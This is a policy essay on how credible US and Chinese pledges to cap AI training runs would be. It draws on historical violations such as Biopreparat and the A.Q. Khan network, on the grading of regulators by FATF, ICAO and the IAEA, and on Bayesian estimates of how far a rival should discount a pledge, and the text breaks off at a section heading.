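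In *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004), however, Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch found that democracies intervened less reliably than other states when an ally was at war. They attributed this to changes of government and the influence of organised interest groups over a public that pays little attention. Both results can be true, because a democracy may leave an alliance in force and still not fight. Gartzke and Gleditsch's measure is closer to what matters for AI, because a rival gains little from an American training limit that remains law while the Justice Department ignores violations.

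Many alliances do not require members to fight in every case, however, so an ally that stays out of a war has not necessarily broken a promise. Brett Ashley Leeds's *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) compared states' conduct with the terms of their treaties. It found violations more likely among non-democracies, but also among major powers, which can better withstand the consequences. The finding about major powers applies to both the United States and China.

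Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, attributed reliability to the strategic situation and opportunities to renege, not to domestic institutions. If they are right, a rival judging a pledge should first consider how easily the government could get away with a forbidden training run, and then whether it is a democracy.

All these studies have the same limitation when applied to AI. A government honours an alliance by sending its own army, but to honour a training limit it has to restrain companies. The studies therefore provide evidence about whether a government is willing to keep a pledge, but almost none about whether it has the power, knowledge or reach to make companies comply.

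### Promises that ended after an election

The United States has repeatedly left agreements after the presidency changed parties, including the Paris climate agreement twice. The nuclear deal with Iran is a closer parallel to AI, because it limited a dangerous technology and included China. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. President Obama made the deal without congressional approval. During the talks, Senator Tom Cotton wrote an open letter warning Iran's leaders that a later president could easily reverse it. Trump withdrew in May 2018, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits.

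The alliance studies do not contradict this record, because alliances are usually formal treaties. Myrick argues that polarisation has pushed presidents towards informal agreements, like those of autumn 2026, which don't need support from both parties. A president can still leave a treaty the Senate has approved, as Trump did in November 2020 with the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed surveillance planes over one another's territory. Tufts University's *Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments* found that public opinion on the withdrawal divided by party.

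Withdrawing from a treaty is different from violating it, and some of the most cooperative countries withdraw often. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit* counts more than 4,800 treaty withdrawals between 1919 and 2019. Canada and Sweden were among the states most prone to withdraw, even relative to the number of treaties they had joined. States left security agreements less often than economic or environmental ones.

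Withdrawing from a treaty still harms a country's relations abroad. Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, compared how often states ratified treaties with a country before and after it left one. The remaining members of the abandoned treaty ratified 7 to 8 percent fewer treaties with the country that had left, while other states did not change their behaviour. China belongs to the Paris Agreement, so it is among the states Schmidt would expect to react to a withdrawal from it. At home, one withdrawal may make the next easier. According to Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow*, withdrawal can weaken support for international institutions, particularly among the leader's own base, although the effects seem limited.

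When a state publicly withdraws from a pledge, its rival at least knows the pledge is over. If Washington openly abandoned a training limit, Beijing could respond within days. A rival cannot respond to a violation it does not know about, and an authoritarian state committed the largest known secret violation.

### Biopreparat

In 1971 the Soviet leadership secretly ordered a new biological weapons programme based on genetic engineering. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention the following year, and in 1973 it set up Biopreparat as civilian cover. According to Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, Biopreparat reported to a civilian ministry but got its money and most of its staff from the Defence Ministry. Many of its sites also made medicines and veterinary products, which gave them a legitimate reason to own fermenters. The programme employed about 65,000 people, roughly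 30,000 of them at Biopreparat.

The government kept the secret partly by hiding it from its own scientists. Many accepted jobs to study how viruses or bacteria cause disease. Those with second-level clearance learned that the work had a military purpose, but their superiors told them it was only for defence against American weapons. Those with third-level clearance learned that the programme was offensive. Vladimir Pasechnik got his own laboratory in 1974, with an unlimited budget and 400 scientists, supposedly to do basic research as good as the West's. He realised what the laboratory was for only after it was running, according to The Guardian (2001).

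A Soviet scientist who objected to the secret biological weapons program had no free newspaper, independent court or opposition politician to turn to, and the KGB watched the staff. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed dozens of people, officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence had accounts from four Soviet informants by March 1980, but they didn't settle what had caused the outbreak. The first senior insider to tell a foreign government about the program was Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force.

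Mikhail Gorbachev then used his control over the programme to make it look open. Smithson reports that the Politburo approved a plan to invite British and American experts to carefully cleaned facilities, and that Gorbachev specified that weapons work should resume after they left. The staff memorised cover stories, but the visitors noticed aerosol test chambers and more safety equipment than the supposed research required, and concluded that their hosts were misrepresenting the work.

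President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet biological weapons programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention, and he ordered it closed. But officials soon played down what the programme had achieved and went back to blaming the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak on contaminated meat. Even a leader who wants to comply may therefore not get honest answers from a secretive bureaucracy.

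American institutions exposed a much smaller violation in the same field. President Richard Nixon ordered the government to destroy its toxin stocks in 1970, but the CIA kept about 11 grams of shellfish poison. A Senate committee under Frank Church revealed this in a public hearing in 1975. Five years is slow, but the Soviet system did not expose a violation involving tens of thousands of people until it was close to collapse.

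A very large training run would probably be harder for China to hide than Biopreparat was for the Soviet Union. Little of a biological laboratory's work is visible from outside, whereas the data centres for such a run need a conspicuous amount of power and cooling. But an AI lab needs far fewer people than Biopreparat did, and the same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work.

### A Chinese pledge about hacking

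A more recent Chinese promise tests the argument that state control makes a pledge believable more directly than the Soviet case does. In September 2015 Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. In June 2016 the security firm FireEye reported that break-ins by the Chinese groups it tracked had fallen sharply. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and FireEye thought that military reforms and American pressure had contributed to it.

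In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a years-long hacking campaign. The indictment alleged that they worked for a technology company in Tianjin and acted with the local bureau of China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the allegations. If the charges are accurate, a private company carried out hacking that the government had promised not to support.

The argument from control also depends on companies obeying, which the foam makers that used CFC-11 did not do for years.

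### Who can see inside an AI company

Companies in politically open countries can still be secretive. In early 2023 a hacker stole details about OpenAI's technology from its internal messaging system. The company told its employees and board but not the FBI, and the public learned of the theft only when The New York Times reported it in July 2024. Until May 2024, OpenAI could also cancel the vested shares of departing employees who refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox exposed it.

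In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the employees were not yet illegal.

California responded with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and has extra requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish their methods for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, meaning risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. They must also send summaries of the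 risks from models they use only internally to the state's emergency office. Neither Trump's voluntary framework nor China's registration rules cover such models.

All covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. But the definition is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer counts only if this substantially raises the risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company that spends $1 billion on a training run.

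SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees who warn the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act. It protects those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who only schedules jobs on the chips might not be covered. California's general whistleblower law is broader but concerns violations of statutes and regulations, so an employee who reported that a lab had exceeded a limit in an informal agreement with China could not point to a broken law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect AI workers nationwide, but it had apparently not become law by early December 2026.

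China also encourages some insiders to report their employers. Since 2021 its market regulator has offered rewards of up to 1 million yuan, about $140,000, for information on serious violations. These reports can help the government learn what firms do without the public finding out. People who warn others directly take a greater risk. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor, for telling colleagues about a new virus that resembled SARS. He died of the virus the next month, and the authorities later withdrew the reprimand.

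### When the public can see and when a rival can

Much of the information SB 53 requires goes to officials, not the public. California exempts the incident reports from its public records law, and the annual summary the state must publish from 2027 will be anonymized. Beijing will be able to read the companies' published safety methods, but not individual incident reports or the Trump administration's unpublished review framework.

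Neither country protects insiders who report violations directly to the other. An American who gave Chinese diplomats the technical records of a secret training run could be charged with economic espionage, and a Chinese engineer who gave such records to American diplomats could be prosecuted under the Counter-Espionage Law, which China broadened in 2023. The letter that exposed Toshiba Machine went to a committee of allies, but the United States and China have no comparable body. An AI agreement could create a joint office to receive such reports and require both governments to protect the people who make them, though a Chinese engineer would need a lot of courage to rely on that protection.

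A rival may also refuse to believe what it sees. Nixon publicly ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and reporters watched the weapons being destroyed. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas (2016) recounts in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the KGB kept telling Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme continued. One theory was that Washington had closed its own laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies.

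That suspicion would be even easier to hold about AI, where companies do most of the work. Washington had also encouraged the original suspicion by running a covert disinformation campaign in the late 1960s, which implied that it had a secret biological weapons programme. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. A free press does not reassure a foreign government that thinks the press is being fooled.

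Sometimes a rival government knows about a violation that is hidden from the public. Britain and the United States kept Pasechnik's account secret at first and raised it with Moscow in private, partly to avoid damaging Gorbachev. No Soviet leader faced audience costs, because the public had not heard the account. Smithson thinks the two governments never applied enough pressure to close the programme.

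### Which system does better

| Condition | Which system does better | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Will | Neither clearly, though democracies keep formal alliances better when leaders change | Moderate for alliances, weak for AI |
| Power | Authoritarian states, over a few large firms and at short notice | Fairly strong for single orders, weak for lasting limits |
| Knowledge | Neither government clearly knows more, but outsiders learn more about a democracy | Fairly strong, from a small number of cases |
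| Reach | Authoritarian states slightly, until a lab publishes its model | Weak |

The authoritarian advantage in power would be much smaller against a democracy whose law already set a training limit, which American law does not.

Knowing about violations matters more for a rival's confidence, because a violation discovered in time does less damage than one the rival never hears about. Washington is more likely than Beijing to abandon a training limit openly after an election. Beijing is better placed to exceed one in secret, and a rival would have fewer independent sources to warn it. Openness therefore does more than control to make a pledge believable when a secret violation would be dangerous. But reporters and courts cannot expose what nobody outside a company knows, so the advantage is modest while American labs have no federal duty to report their training runs.

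## How outsiders can grade a state's oversight of its industry

A government that doubts a rival's AI pledge can inspect the rival's labs and data centres itself or judge how well the rival's own regulator inspects them. Governments already grade one another's regulators in banking, aviation and nuclear energy.

### Checking the firm or checking the regulator

Harack and colleagues call the two approaches direct and indirect verification, and do not recommend either. They expect the inspecting state to prefer direct verification, because it gives more reliable information, and the inspected state to prefer indirect verification, because its own officials can keep foreigners away from its secrets.

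*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the best-known indirect scheme for AI, in which an International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. National regulators would regulate the labs, and the organisation would judge whether each country's oversight met an international minimum. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and they could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Certification might require a country to write these trade bans into its own law. Members would then no longer need to act together to punish an offender, only to spare one. The proposal does not cover military AI.

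Direct checks are better than grading the regulator for verifying a ceiling on the largest training runs, since there are few sites to visit and a single missed run breaks the pledge. A good grade for a regulator does not prove that no forbidden run took place. Grading is more useful where foreigners have too much to inspect, such as incident reporting, smaller data centres, and third countries where a lab might rent chips.

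### Money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering. It grades each country's laws against 40 recommendations, on a scale from compliant to non-compliant. It separately rates how well the country's system achieves 11 goals in practice, as high, substantial, moderate or low.

Experts from other governments score each country. They read its laws, visit to question officials and banks, and write a report, which FATF's members debate and adopt. For the latest American evaluation, the experts visited from March 9 to 27, 2026, the members adopted the report in October, and FATF published it on December 1. According to Pycraft's *FATF US evaluation 2026* (2026), the United States did well on nine of the 11 goals and was at least largely compliant with 30 of the 40 recommendations. It scored low on knowing who owns companies,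 and on supervising lawyers, accountants and other professionals outside finance. It now has three years to complete a list of reforms.

Countries with worse results can end up on FATF's "grey list". A listed country has promised to fix specific faults by agreed dates, and FATF monitors its progress (FATF, *grey list*, 2026). Four countries joined the list in 2026, including Kuwait and Iraq (New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs, *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring*, 2026). On October 30, FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, which left about 18 countries and territories. Vietnam stayed on the list, with a warning about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, 2026).

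FATF's separate blacklist covers Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against the first two and to have banks apply extra checks to Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

### Aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, audits the national regulators that supervise airlines. Its auditors work through several hundred standard questions, and a country's score is the percentage it answers satisfactorily. Five of the eight topics covered concern what a regulator needs, such as laws, trained staff and manuals. The other three concern what it does, which is issue licences, monitor the companies that hold them and resolve safety problems. The world average score is roughly 70 percent. Countries tend to do best on legislation and worst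 on qualified technical staff, probably because passing a law costs less than employing inspectors.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) publishes the results of its audits but cannot ground an aircraft. Other governments impose the penalties, as Trager and colleagues describe. If the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it can keep that country's airlines out of the United States, though it usually lets existing flights continue and blocks new ones. China accepts foreign flight crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards.

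In June 2015, ICAO publicly flagged a "significant safety concern" about Thailand, whose regulator had not properly checked its airlines before certifying them. Japan and South Korea had already blocked new Thai flights that spring. Thailand set up a new regulator within months and began recertifying its international airlines. ICAO lifted the warning in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore Thailand's top rating until 2025.

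### Nuclear material

Each state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks them against its own evidence. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes three kinds of information that the agency compares about once a year: what the state declares, what inspectors find, and what analysts learn from open sources and other governments. The agency's open-source database collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day.

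Every plant that holds nuclear material must list it by type, quantity and location. The agency then calculates how much is missing:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The same calculation works for chips. Suppose a cloud provider starts the year with 100,000 H100s, buys 40,000 and sells 10,000. It should end the year with 130,000. If inspectors count 127,000, then 3,000 are missing, enough to perform 10^25 operations in just over three months.

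The IAEA sets a threshold for how much missing nuclear material matters. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms, roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. For a ceiling of 10^27 operations, the equivalent would be about 80,000 missing H100s, enough to reach that ceiling in a year.

Chips are easier to count than plutonium. A plant that separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent could lose track of 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, without anyone knowing for certain. But plutonium in a sealed store is not in use, whereas a chip in its proper rack may be used for a forbidden model, so an inventory of chips would also need usage logs. Krawec thinks such inventories would be hard to introduce soon because no body has the authority to demand them, but that independent researchers could build an open-source database on AI without anyone's permission.

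When the International Atomic Energy Agency finds a violation, its 35-state board can refer the matter to the UN Security Council. In 1992 inspectors' samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The board reported North Korea to the Security Council the next year, but it went on to build nuclear weapons.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA mostly visited sites that Iraq had declared, and missed a large secret nuclear programme elsewhere. In response, the agency drew up an additional agreement in 1997 that gives inspectors more information and wider access. Similarly, a scheme that checks only the data centres on a government's own list would miss any that the government left off.

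A smaller arrangement may suit two rivals better. In 1991 Argentina and Brazil, which had both run secretive nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency to account for their nuclear material. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants, and the IAEA verifies the results. The two countries had already begun to reconcile, though, and neither had a nuclear arsenal to protect.

### Do grades change what governments do?

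The evidence is strongest for smaller countries that need foreign banks or airline routes. Morse found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that countries on FATF's lists criminalized terrorist financing faster than comparable unlisted countries. Kida and Paetzold estimated in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021) that grey-listing reduced capital inflows to developing and emerging economies by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Monaco joined the grey list in June 2024 and had substantially completed its action plan by October 2026, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026).

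These results mostly concern whether governments carried out reforms, which is a lower standard than whether crime fell. Pol's estimate of how little criminal money the rules affect suggests that a country can adopt every recommendation and still have little effect on most criminals.

Large countries respond less reliably. In 2016 FATF rated the United States non-compliant on company ownership. Congress then passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required companies to tell the Treasury who owned them. In 2024 FATF raised the rating to largely compliant, partly because of that law, according to JD Supra. The bad grade may have helped the law pass, though American prosecutors and campaigners had wanted one like it for years.

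The reform did not last. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted about 99 percent of the companies the law had covered, according to GAO, Congress's auditing office. It made the exemption for American companies permanent in August 2026. According to FATF's new report, the original plan covered 32 million companies, while the current rules cover about 11,700 foreign ones a year. The Treasury also intends to delete information that American companies had already filed. The Treasury's press release in November emphasised FATF's praise for the rest of the system.

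China has moved in the opposite direction. FATF's 2019 evaluation also gave it a low rating on company ownership, and in November 2024 Beijing began requiring most companies to register their real owners. The grade identified a real fault in both countries, but whether anyone fixed it depended on domestic politics. Hidden ownership matters for AI too, because a lab can rent chips through a shell company.

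### Laws for show, political scores and powerful states

A government can pass a law to please the graders and then ignore it. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) describes two common ways for certification to fail: the certified party never puts the label's requirements into practice, or it meets them all and the scheme still misses its goal. FATF added its ratings for results in 2013 partly because it had learned too little from whether a country's laws were good. Graders should also check whether officials use the information they collect. For example, GAO found that six federal agencies with early access to the American ownership register searched it much less after October 2024, and three of them left the pilot programme.

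Even a strong regulator can fail where it relies on the company. The FAA, one of the world's most respected aviation regulators, let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and China's regulator grounded the aircraft two days before the FAA did. Graders of AI oversight should therefore trace a few real cases, asking who noticed the problem, when the regulator heard about it and how it responded. They should be especially wary if only the developer has tested a model.

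Scores can also be political. In 2021 India's foreign minister said that India's efforts had kept Pakistan on the grey list, which Pakistan took as proof of bias. That year the World Bank abandoned its *Doing Business* rankings after investigators found that staff had altered data under pressure from the bank's leaders, raising China from 85th place to 78th in the 2018 edition. Graders can limit this by asking narrow factual questions, publishing the reasons for each score, and giving the government a right of reply. Rivals scoring each other would still be tempted to mark low, so they would probably do better to use experts from third countries or have an outside body verify the results, as the IAEA does for Argentina and Brazil.

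The hardest objection to outside grading is that powerful states may escape it. Money Laundering Bulletin's *The US might deserve poor marks in FATF's fifth MER* discusses whether FATF would ever grey-list the United States, which it has not done so far. IAEA inspections have a similar gap, because states without nuclear weapons must accept inspections of all their nuclear material, while the United States and China choose which civilian sites to offer. Any grading of AI oversight would mainly concern these same two countries.

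Trade bans would not solve this problem, since few countries could do without every product made with American or Chinese AI. Bans might work against a small country that hosts data centres for foreign labs. For Washington and Beijing, a grade is mainly useful as information, even if no one imposes a penalty. A government's refusal to be graded at all also gives its rival some information, though the refusal may reflect worry about espionage as much as a plan to cheat.

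### A scorecard for AI oversight

A grader could score each of five items from 0 to 2. A government would get 2 if it had a measure in place for AI and had used it, 1 if the measure was partial or had worked only in a related field, and 0 if it had nothing that outsiders could see.

| Item | What would earn a 2 | United States, December 2026 | China, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power to stop a training run | A published law, and an order issued under it | 1: export controls can cut off foreign users, but no statute covers training | 1: officials have halted other kinds of business by order, but no AI statute covers training |
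| Inspectors and access | Trained staff who can enter any large data centre and read its logs | 1: officials test some models by agreement | 1: officials assess models offered to the public |
| Register of large compute | A complete list of large sites, checked against chip sales and electricity use | 0: no national register | 0: no register that outsiders can see |
| Penalties imposed | Fines or prosecutions for breaking AI limits | 1: penalties for illegal exports to China | 1: large fines on technology firms for other offences |
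| Tested shutdown | A timed exercise on a real training run | 1: Anthropic withdrew two finished models within hours | 1: chatbots switched off a feature during an exam |

The last Chinese entry covers June 2025, when Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot disabled photo recognition in their chatbots during the national university entrance exam to prevent cheating. The companies acted at about the same time, which suggests official coordination, though it is unclear who gave the instruction. Like the American example, the restriction applied to finished products and did not interrupt any training.

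The United States and China have the same scores, but the scores would be hard to raise for different reasons. The US government mostly needs a statute, while the Chinese government could create a register and send inspectors by order but would have to let outsiders see enough to trust them.

Adding up the scores would be misleading, because strength on one item, such as legal power, does not make up for a gap in another, such as the register. The lowest score is a better summary, and it is zero for both countries.

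Grading a state only on what outsiders can see will sometimes be unfair. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left defence out of its comparison because governments often don't publish their defence rules, and outsiders can't tell a secret rule from a missing one. The same problem applies to the White House's unpublished framework for testing models and to oral guidance to a Chinese lab. A government that wanted credit for such measures could disclose them to the graders in confidence.

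The scorecard is also a poor measure of a state's will to comply. The Soviet Union would have scored well on its power over Biopreparat and its knowledge of what went on there, even while it used Biopreparat to violate the Biological Weapons Convention. Penalties come closest to measuring will, since a government that fines a favoured company gives something up to enforce its rules. But a state that wanted to cheat could still enforce the rules against every lab except one.

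The shutdown exercise would be the quickest of the five items to arrange, because a willing lab could take part without any new law. The national authority would order the lab to pause a large run without telling it the date in advance, and observers would time how long the chips took to stop. Labs save their progress regularly, so the run could resume with little lost. In the earlier example of a 90-day run costing $1.4 billion, an hour's pause would waste about $650,000 of chip time, which the government could reimburse.

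Such a run would draw nearly 500 megawatts, so foreign observers could watch the power drop at an agreed electricity meter without seeing the model or its data. A lab might cheat by moving the work to another site, so observers would also need readings from the company's other data centres. The exercise would show that the order reached the right people and that they obeyed it, but not that the government could find a run that a lab was trying to hide. Graders could test that separately by having a lab secretly start a harmless run above an agreed size and requiring the regulator to find it from its own records.

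## How far a rival should discount a pledge

A rival cannot measure the chance that a government will keep its pledge, but it can work out what follows from its own guesses. All the probabilities in these estimates are illustrative, because nobody has data on how often labs break AI agreements.

### How small risks add up

Suppose two governments agree on a training ceiling, and one of them has five labs that could exceed it. Each lab has a 2 percent chance per year of doing so against its government's wishes. The chance that all five comply is 0.98^5, or 90.4 percent, so the chance of at least one violation is 9.6 percent. For *n* developers with a yearly chance *p* each, it is

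1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the pledge also covered a hundred small developers, each with a 0.5 percent chance of violating it in a given year, the chance of at least one violation among them would be 39 percent a year, even though each is only a quarter as likely as a lab to violate it. Over a three-year pledge, the chance of at least one violation rises to 26 percent for the labs as a group and 78 percent for the small developers.

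The formula assumes that violations are independent, which is probably false because labs face the same competitive pressures. Suppose a race for some new capability raises each lab's chance of a violation to 11 percent in one year out of ten, and the chance is 1 percent in the other nine, so the average is still 2 percent. The chance of at least one violation in a year falls slightly, to 8.8 percent, but the chance of two or more rises from 0.4 to 1.1 percent. The chance of any violation could be as low as 2 percent if the five labs always violate the pledge together, or as high as 10 percent if their violations never coincide. For the hundred developers, the range is 0.5 to 50 percent. If labs copy a competitor that gets away with a violation, the 2 percent estimate is too low.

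### Reading a violation

These figures describe a sincere government, one that wants its firms to comply. An insincere government orders or tolerates violations. Suppose the rival initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other government is insincere. Suppose also that an insincere government exceeds the ceiling every year, and that the rival detects this 60 percent of the time. A sincere government's labs exceed the ceiling in about 10 percent of years, as in the five-lab example, and the rival always detects it.

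Of 100 such governments, the 20 insincere ones produce 12 visible violations and the 80 sincere ones produce 8. A rival that sees a violation should therefore raise its estimate of the probability that the government is insincere from 20 percent to 60 percent (12 out of 20). This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence.

If oversight is weak and a sincere government's labs exceed the ceiling in 40 percent of years, the 80 sincere governments produce 32 visible violations. Only 12 of the 44 visible violations then come from insincere governments, so the chance that a violator is insincere is 27 percent. A pledge that covered the hundred small developers would lead to nearly the same level of suspicion, because together they produce a violation in about 40 percent of years.

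With strong oversight, the pledge fails in 28 of the 100 cases, 20 with insincere governments and 8 with sincere but unlucky ones. With weak oversight, it fails in 52. The rival should therefore discount the pledge almost twice as much when oversight is weak, even though a violation then looks more innocent and gives the rival less reason to be angry.

The result depends heavily on the initial suspicion. After the same violation under strong oversight, an official whose suspicion started at 5 percent ends at 24 percent, and one who started at 50 percent ends at 86 percent, though both have reasoned correctly. American officials might start with a high suspicion of China because of its record. Lincy (2021) told a congressional commission that past nuclear and missile transfers by Chinese state-owned firms still cause problems. Chinese officials can point to the agreements that Washington has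 abandoned, although an open withdrawal is poor evidence of secret cheating.

### How weak control gives a cheating state cover

A government has plausible deniability when it can disown an act and outsiders cannot prove that it was involved. Weak oversight of companies makes this easy. Suppose the rival retaliates only if it thinks the government is more likely than not to be insincere. After a visible violation, the rival puts the probability of insincerity at 60 percent if oversight is strong and 27 percent if it is weak. An insincere government therefore suffers retaliation under strong oversight but escapes it under weak oversight, though it has done the same thing in both cases.

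The rival can reduce this advantage by treating weak oversight as evidence of insincerity. If 80 percent of insincere governments leave oversight weak and only 30 percent of sincere ones do, then weak oversight alone raises the rival's estimate of the chance that a government is insincere from 20 to 40 percent, and a violation raises it to 50. This is fair only if the government could have strengthened its oversight. A government whose courts have just struck down its licensing law deserves more patience than one that never proposed a law.

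### What the government does next

The government usually responds to a violation, and its response gives the rival more evidence. Suppose sincere governments prosecute the lab 90 percent of the time and insincere ones 30 percent. Under strong oversight, a prosecution lowers the rival's suspicion that the government is insincere from 60 to 33 percent, and a failure to prosecute raises it to 91 percent.

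| Rival's suspicion of insincerity, starting at 20% | Strong oversight | Weak oversight |
|---|---|---|
| After a year with no visible violation | 10% | 14% |
| After a violation | 60% | 27% |
| After a violation and a prosecution | 33% | 11% |
| After a violation and no prosecution | 91% | 72% |

The last figure for weak oversight, 72 percent, is probably too high, because a government that cannot supervise its labs may also be unable to convict them. If sincere governments with weak oversight could prosecute only half the time, suspicion after a failure to prosecute would be 34 percent.

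An insincere government that knows its rival is watching can also prosecute a scapegoat. If such governments prosecuted 80 percent of the time, a prosecution would lower the rival's suspicion only from 60 to 57 percent. Better evidence comes from responses that would hurt a cheating government, such as deleting the forbidden model in front of inspectors or letting foreigners question the managers.

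### A.Q. Khan's confession

Abdul Qadeer Khan ran Pakistan's main uranium enrichment laboratory. From the late 1980s he and a network of foreign businessmen sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The network collapsed after American and European authorities diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts in October 2003. In February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television and said that the government had not authorised his sales. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Khan spent five years under house arrest, but Pakistan never let American or international investigators question him directly.

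Khan's network had features of a private business. Its members made a great deal of money, traded through Dubai and had parts made in Malaysia. But the state owned his laboratory and the army guarded it, so it is hard to believe that whole centrifuges left without any officer noticing. In 2008 Khan said that the army had supervised a shipment to North Korea. Pakistan denied this. Khan had an obvious interest in spreading the blame, and the government had an interest in his confession.

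A confession followed by a pardon should barely change a rival's estimate of whether the government was complicit. A sincere government might have pardoned Khan because he was a national hero, while a complicit one might have feared what he could say in court. Pakistan's refusal to let outsiders question him is somewhat stronger evidence of complicity, although any government with nuclear weapons would worry about what else he might reveal.

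### Li Fangwei and a decade of complaints

The case of Li Fangwei, a Chinese businessman also known as Karl Lee, is a closer parallel to AI because his companies were private. *Karl Lee's Network Lives On* (Krzyzaniak, 2023) reports that he was a major supplier to Iran's missile programme from 2006 until at least 2014, selling it gyroscopes, graphite and high-strength steel. The UN Security Council banned such supplies in December 2006, with China voting in favour.

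The United States penalised the Chinese company LIMMT as early as 2004, according to King's College London's *Wanted* (2014). The Institute for Science and International Security's *State Department Cables United States Pressures China over LIMMT to No Avail* describes at least four years of American requests to China under two presidents. U.S. State Department cables show that China's answers varied. In 2008, an official called LIMMT China's "number one case of importance" and promised punishment (*Additional Information on LIMMT Shared with China*, 2008). In March 2009, an official asked whether the goods were specifically controlled (*China Urged to Halt LIMMT's Continued Proliferation to Iran's Missile Program*, 2009). In April, the Americans were told that "China's business is its own business" (*China Informed of LIMMT Alias Designations*, 2009).

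Some evidence suggests that China's controls were simply poor. An American cable described by The Washington Times (2011) attributed the problem to China's dependence on foreign tips and its reluctance to use "catch-all" controls, which require a licence for any item the exporter knows is meant for a weapon, even if it is unlisted. Li also kept changing company names. However, the same newspaper quoted John Tkacik, a former State Department intelligence specialist, who thought Beijing was "aiding and abetting" the trade. A columnist in Forbes (2015) asked why a state that tracked dissidents around the clock could not catch one metals dealer.

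American prosecutors charged Li in 2009 and again in 2014, when they also seized nearly $7 million from his front companies. China's foreign ministry objected that Washington was using domestic law to punish Chinese citizens, RFE/RL reported. That objection doesn't answer the complaint, because Beijing could have rejected American sanctions and still enforced the UN ban itself. *Karl Lee, where is he now?* (Liu, 2018) cites Chinese court and company records showing that Li was still active in China.

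Each further year of inaction should have raised American suspicion that Beijing was insincere. Suppose a sincere but weak government fails to stop a dealer it knows about in 70 percent of years, and an insincere one in 95 percent. If suspicion starts at 20 percent, one year's failure raises it to 25 percent and ten years' failures raise it to 84. The 84 percent figure assumes that each year is an independent test, but one gap in the law, or one local official protecting Li, could have caused the failure every year. Even so, after so many complaints about a named man with a factory in Dalian, unwillingness is the more likely explanation. Beijing may have tolerated the sales without ordering them, because stopping them would have looked like obeying Washington.

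Krzyzaniak discusses a German documentary that uses a neighbour's account and other circumstantial evidence to suggest that China arrested Li in 2019. If it did, Beijing got little credit abroad because it kept the arrest secret. According to an American indictment, the trade continued anyway, with an associate helping to supply Iran with missile-grade graphite through one of Li's companies until September 2022.

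For an AI agreement, both cases suggest that a rival should give notice early and in writing. A government can plausibly be unaware of a lab's first hidden training run, but not of a second one at a site its rival has already named.

### Do most violations come from inability?

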